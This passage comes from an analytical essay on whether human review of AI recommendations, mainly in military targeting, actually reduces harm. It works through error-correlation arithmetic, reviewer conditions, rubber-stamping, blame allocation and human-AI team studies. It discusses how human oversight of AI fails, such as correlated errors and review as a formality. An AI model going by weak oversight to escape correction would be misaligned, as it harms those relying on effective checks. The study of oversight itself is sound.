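Research on images altered to fool software gives the first argument some support. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) points out that people easily recognise some objects that software misidentifies in these images. But people also make mistakes that software doesn't, so human review helps only if the reviewer can tell whether the mistake is their own or the software's.

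The fourth argument is accountability. An officer who expects to answer for a strike may check it more carefully, but holding someone responsible afterwards doesn't undo the harm. Accountability can be a good reason to involve a person even if it makes the system no safer, and it should then be a separate claim in the safety case.

The evidence also has to show how much human oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is the standard Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. An officer's signature shows only that the officer approved the strike. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly warns that a recorded review may be weak evidence that an organisation could have detected or stopped a mistake.

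### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 2 percent of them are wrong. A reviewer with separate information might catch 90 percent of the 20 errors and leave 2. A reviewer who reads the same faulty record as the software might catch only 30 percent and leave 14. Suppose also that both reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of the 980 correct recommendations.

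| | No reviewer | Reviewer with separate information | Reviewer with the same faulty record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| Errors left | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 49 | 49 |

It is tempting to multiply the two error rates, so that a 2 percent error rate and a 10 percent miss rate leave 0.2 percent of recommendations wrong. That works only if the errors are unrelated. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the general formula:

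probability that both are wrong = m × h + ρ × √[m(1 − m) × h(1 − h)]

where m is the machine's error rate, h is the human's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With m = 0.02 and h = 0.10, a correlation of zero leaves 2 errors in 1,000, and a correlation of only 0.29 leaves 14. The highest possible correlation at these error rates is about 0.43, at which point the reviewer misses every error the machine makes. At Minab, the software and the people who checked its targets relied on much the same outdated record.

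Reviewers with good information of their own can still be swayed by the machine's answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Wrong rejections matter too. If every mistake were equally bad, the better reviewer in the table would raise the number of mistakes from 20 to 51. Review is worthwhile only if

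errors caught × harm of an error > correct recommendations rejected × harm of a rejection + cost of the review

Leaving aside the cost of the review, the better reviewer is justified only if an error is at least 2.7 times as harmful as a wrong rejection (49 ÷ 18), and the other only if it is at least 8.2 times as harmful. A strike on a school is far worse than a missed chance to destroy an empty barracks. But if the software has correctly identified an incoming missile, rejecting its advice may kill as many people as a mistaken launch.

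A reviewer can also lead to more errors by reassuring commanders about bad software. Suppose an army would use software without review only if at most 2 percent of its recommendations were wrong, but accepts 5 percent because an officer will check them. If the officer catches 30 percent of the errors, 35 remain in every 1,000 recommendations, compared with at most 20 if the army had used the better software without review.

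### What a reviewer needs

For a reviewer to catch an error, several things have to go right. The reviewer must have information that reveals the error, enough time to examine it, the competence to understand it and the authority to refuse. The workload must also be light enough for the reviewer to check properly. If each condition holds 90 percent of the time when the others do, the reviewer catches

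0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59 percent

of errors, which leaves about 8 of the 20. To catch 90 percent, each condition must hold about 98 percent of the time. The result can't be higher than the weakest condition, so if only 30 percent of errors show up in the reviewer's information, more training or time cannot raise the catch rate above 30 percent.

| Condition | How to measure it |
|---|---|
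| Independent information | Plant errors in the software's source data and see whether reviewers find them elsewhere |
| Time | Compare the time available with the time a full check takes in practice |
| Competence | Test reviewers without a time limit on a mixture of right and wrong recommendations |
| Authority to refuse | Count how often commanders overrule refusals, and check what happens to the careers of those who refuse |
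| Manageable workload | Compare catch rates early and late in a shift, and on quiet and busy days |

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw a similar list from philosophy, law and psychology: the person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. They count dull work as a threat to self-control because nobody can stay attentive to it for long. They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work.

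The most direct way to test reviewers is to mix recommendations known to be wrong with the real ones, as airports test baggage screeners with pictures of weapons. Someone outside the review team adds the wrong recommendations, counts how many the reviewers reject and withdraws the rest before anyone can act on them. If reviewers reject 45 of 50, the observed catch rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 78 to 97 percent.

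Such a test can easily overstate how well reviewers catch errors. If 1,000 recommendations already contain 20 errors, planting 50 others will more than triple the error rate, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. It is better to spread the planted errors over several weeks. They must also resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch 90 percent of mislabelled photographs may catch far fewer outdated records.

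A test that counts only the errors caught would give a perfect score to someone who rejects everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends including statements that are surprising but true, and penalising people who change them. A targeting test could include correctly identified military buildings that look civilian. Supervisors can also recheck a sample of approved recommendations for signs of rubber-stamping, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests.

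### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of human review argue that these conditions seldom hold in practice. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) writes that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Organisations can also give reviewers reasons not to look closely. Amoroso and colleagues quote an Israeli source who said that targeting staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". An officer may also take personal blame for wrongly overriding the software, but can blame the software after wrongly accepting its advice.

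This is a strong objection to review without conditions, but Shereshevsky and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias in their experiment on approving strikes. An organisation can also reward good refusals, stop counting approvals as output and set a minimum time for each check, which *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls a review budget.

If an army requires a proper human check of every target, its reviewers' time limits how many targets it can attack. If each check takes half an hour, 1,000 recommendations need 500 hours, or about 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. An army with 20 reviewers can check 320 a day. If it attacks all 1,000 that day, it cannot cite human review in its safety case for the 680 that were not properly checked.

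### Blame without control

Review can also be unfair to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the person in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators concluded from misleading readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the design of the control room and the plant's poor maintenance also contributed.

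A more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide even though the car's software had also failed to recognise the victim. Experiments suggest that blaming the human is common but not inevitable. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which people blamed humans for crashes even when automation limited the humans' ability to intervene, and another in which humans received less blame as automation increased.

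Operators seem to notice when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and software blocked the ones it rated unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. Those with only one made the best decisions but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

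That experiment suggests that an organisation can't expect people to feel responsible for decisions the software has effectively made for them. It doesn't show that limiting people's choices is safe when software makes mistakes, because the software in the experiment never blocked the right action.

The best reply to Elish's objection is to match responsibility to control. Sterz and colleagues argue that the power, knowledge and self-control a person needs to prevent harm also make that person morally responsible. It is fair to hold an officer responsible for an approval if the officer had an hour, good information and the right to refuse. If a commander allowed the officer only 20 seconds, the commander should answer for that, and whoever maintains the database should answer for its errors. Review remains unfair wherever an organisation won't divide responsibility this way.

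### Are people and machines better together?

The most serious evidence against human review comes from experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

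When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was stronger, adding people made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human review.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, and found the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The average for the older studies is also less certain than it looks, because those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

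Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) explain in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* how a reviewer can lower accuracy. When an AI is right more often than the reviewer, the reviewer improves on it only by correcting more of its errors than he or she introduces. The table gives two of the paper's seven medical datasets and two tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues describe.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
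|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing bowel lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% |

With the knee scans, radiologists corrected 203 of the AI's errors but rejected 249 of its correct answers, while with the bowel lesions, specialists corrected 1,199 errors and rejected 424 correct answers. Across the seven datasets, doctors working with the AI did better than either alone only where the doctors were more accurate than the AI on their own.

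Campagner and colleagues' figures suggest that the failures had a different cause from the "dominance trap" they describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. When a radiologist and the AI disagreed about a knee scan, the radiologist wrongly accepted the AI's answer 21 times and wrongly rejected it 238 times. The other three failures show the same imbalance. The doctors had all recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Asking reviewers to judge first keeps their judgement independent, but it may make them reject more good advice.

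These results don't show that human review makes targeting less safe, because most of the experiments count all mistakes equally. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still reduce harm by preventing the worst errors. Many of the experiments also gave the person and the AI the same material to judge. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is a reason to have the reviewer check information the software doesn't have. But this was only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. The results do mean that nobody should assume a reviewer helps, so an army has to test its software with and without one.

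### Delay and more accurate machines

Checking takes time, and waiting can cost lives. Suppose that 2 percent of proposed strikes are wrong, that a wrong strike kills 20 civilians on average, and that a reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors. Each check then saves an average of

0.02 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.36 lives

Having a person check a target is worthwhile if the check saves more lives than the delay loses, leaving aside valid targets the reviewer wrongly rejects. An ammunition depot will usually still be there tomorrow, so waiting does almost no harm. A launcher about to fire rockets at a town may kill more people during the delay than the check would save.

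Faster software doesn't necessarily give people more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues discuss using AI to detect nuclear missiles, which can arrive less than 30 minutes after launch. If the AI saves five minutes but people need ten to check its result, they have five minutes less to decide. Skipping the check would save time, but an unnoticed false alarm could start a nuclear war.

Delay can also save lives by limiting how many attacks take place. Shereshevsky notes that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. Software that removes this limit could cause far more destruction without anyone breaking the law. He calls this argument theoretical and leaves open whether armies without such software would cause less destruction.

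A harder objection is that machines may soon be much more accurate than their reviewers. On the decision tasks in *AutoAnalysis*, AI alone already did better than people alone. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, or one error in 1,000 recommendations. A reviewer with the same skill as before would reject 50 correct recommendations and have a 90 percent chance of catching the error. Review would then be worthwhile only if an error were more than about 55 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. The reviewer would probably also catch a smaller share of errors, because people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare.

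For some tasks, this will be a good reason to stop reviewing every recommendation, but it is a weaker reason to remove people altogether. Last year's average error rate may not hold after an enemy changes tactics or a database goes out of date, and the same mistake could then affect hundreds of targets at once. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct individual outputs from those who look for problems across many outputs. The second job becomes more valuable than the first as software improves.

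### Alternatives to approving every action

An organisation can involve people without asking them to approve each action, or can use a machine for the second check.

| Arrangement | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person can only veto | Frequent actions that do little harm if wrong | The system acts if nobody looks in time |
| People set limits on place, time and type of target in advance | Predictable areas with few civilians | Conditions can change after the start |
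| A second, independent machine checks | Large numbers of recommendations | Both machines may share the same bad data |
| Full automation | Narrow defensive tasks that allow only seconds | Nobody can correct an unexpected mistake |

The difference between a veto and an approval requirement matters most when the reviewer falls behind. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to check only 40 percent and catches 90 percent of the errors among those. With a veto, the system also acts on the unchecked recommendations, so about 13 errors go ahead. If the system needs approval, those recommendations wait, and on average fewer than one error goes ahead. Waiting is safer for strikes on buildings, but not for missile defence.

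Limits set in advance give a weapon fewer chances to make a mistake. If it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a tank, and the area it may search contains 50 civilian vehicles, it will make an average of 0.1 such mistakes. In a city with 50,000 civilian vehicles, it could make 100. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes the same approach for drone swarms, where people control the mission's purpose and boundaries but not every movement. The person who starts the system can still be responsible for the result. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can foresee that it may make errors and chooses to use it anyway.

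A second machine doesn't get tired, and can compare every target with sources that the first did not use. If it flags 80 percent of the 20 errors in the example, 4 remain. But two machines that use the same database can share its errors just as people do, and a checker that rejects too many correct recommendations can be useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which scores language models as overseers, illustrates its scoring with a model that rejects 99 percent of wrong recommendations but also 58 percent of correct ones. That model would reject 568 of the 980 correct recommendations in the example with 20 errors.

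A second machine may be most useful for selecting which files people review. If it flags 16 of the 20 errors and 5 percent of the correct recommendations, reviewers have 65 files to examine. Four people can spend half an hour on each file in a single shift, while checking every file would take 63 people. But no one would see the other 4 errors, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the unflagged files.

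Full automation is sometimes the safest choice. Kahn explains that F/A-18 pilots keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch. Each launch is much the same, whereas a missile-defence battery may share its airspace with friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. A safety case for automating air defence would therefore also have to cover where the system may fire and how it recognises friendly aircraft.

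### Three tasks put to the test

Suppose a reconnaissance robot finds nobody in a building and its software recommends sending soldiers in. The squad leader sees the same video as the software, so neither knows about a gunman behind a wall, and the leader's approval adds little by itself. But the leader can delay the entry and send another robot through a different door, which takes perhaps a minute and provides independent information. An army could measure how often leaders ask for a second look by hiding people in some of the buildings in a training village.

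The case for review is stronger in bomb disposal, at least when a robot is about to touch a device. Suppose the robot's software proposes a grip and a technician must approve it before the arm moves. Both rely on the same cameras, but the technician may know how local bomb makers work and can ask the rest of the team. The technician usually has only one robot to watch, and the team can refuse the plan. Approval has to come before contact because a radio delay could make a later correction useless. Instructors could test technicians by including dangerous grips among the plans for training devices. Driving the robot to the device needs less human control, and a speed limit and a permitted route may be enough.

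In airport screening, the safety case for keeping humans in the loop depends on which decision they make. Letting officers dismiss explosives alarms after looking again at the same X-ray image can make the system less safe, since professional screeners in one experiment dismissed about half of the true alarms for bare explosives. The case is much stronger for officers who search flagged bags, because the search gives them independent information, and for officers who look for the guns and knives that an explosives detector would miss.
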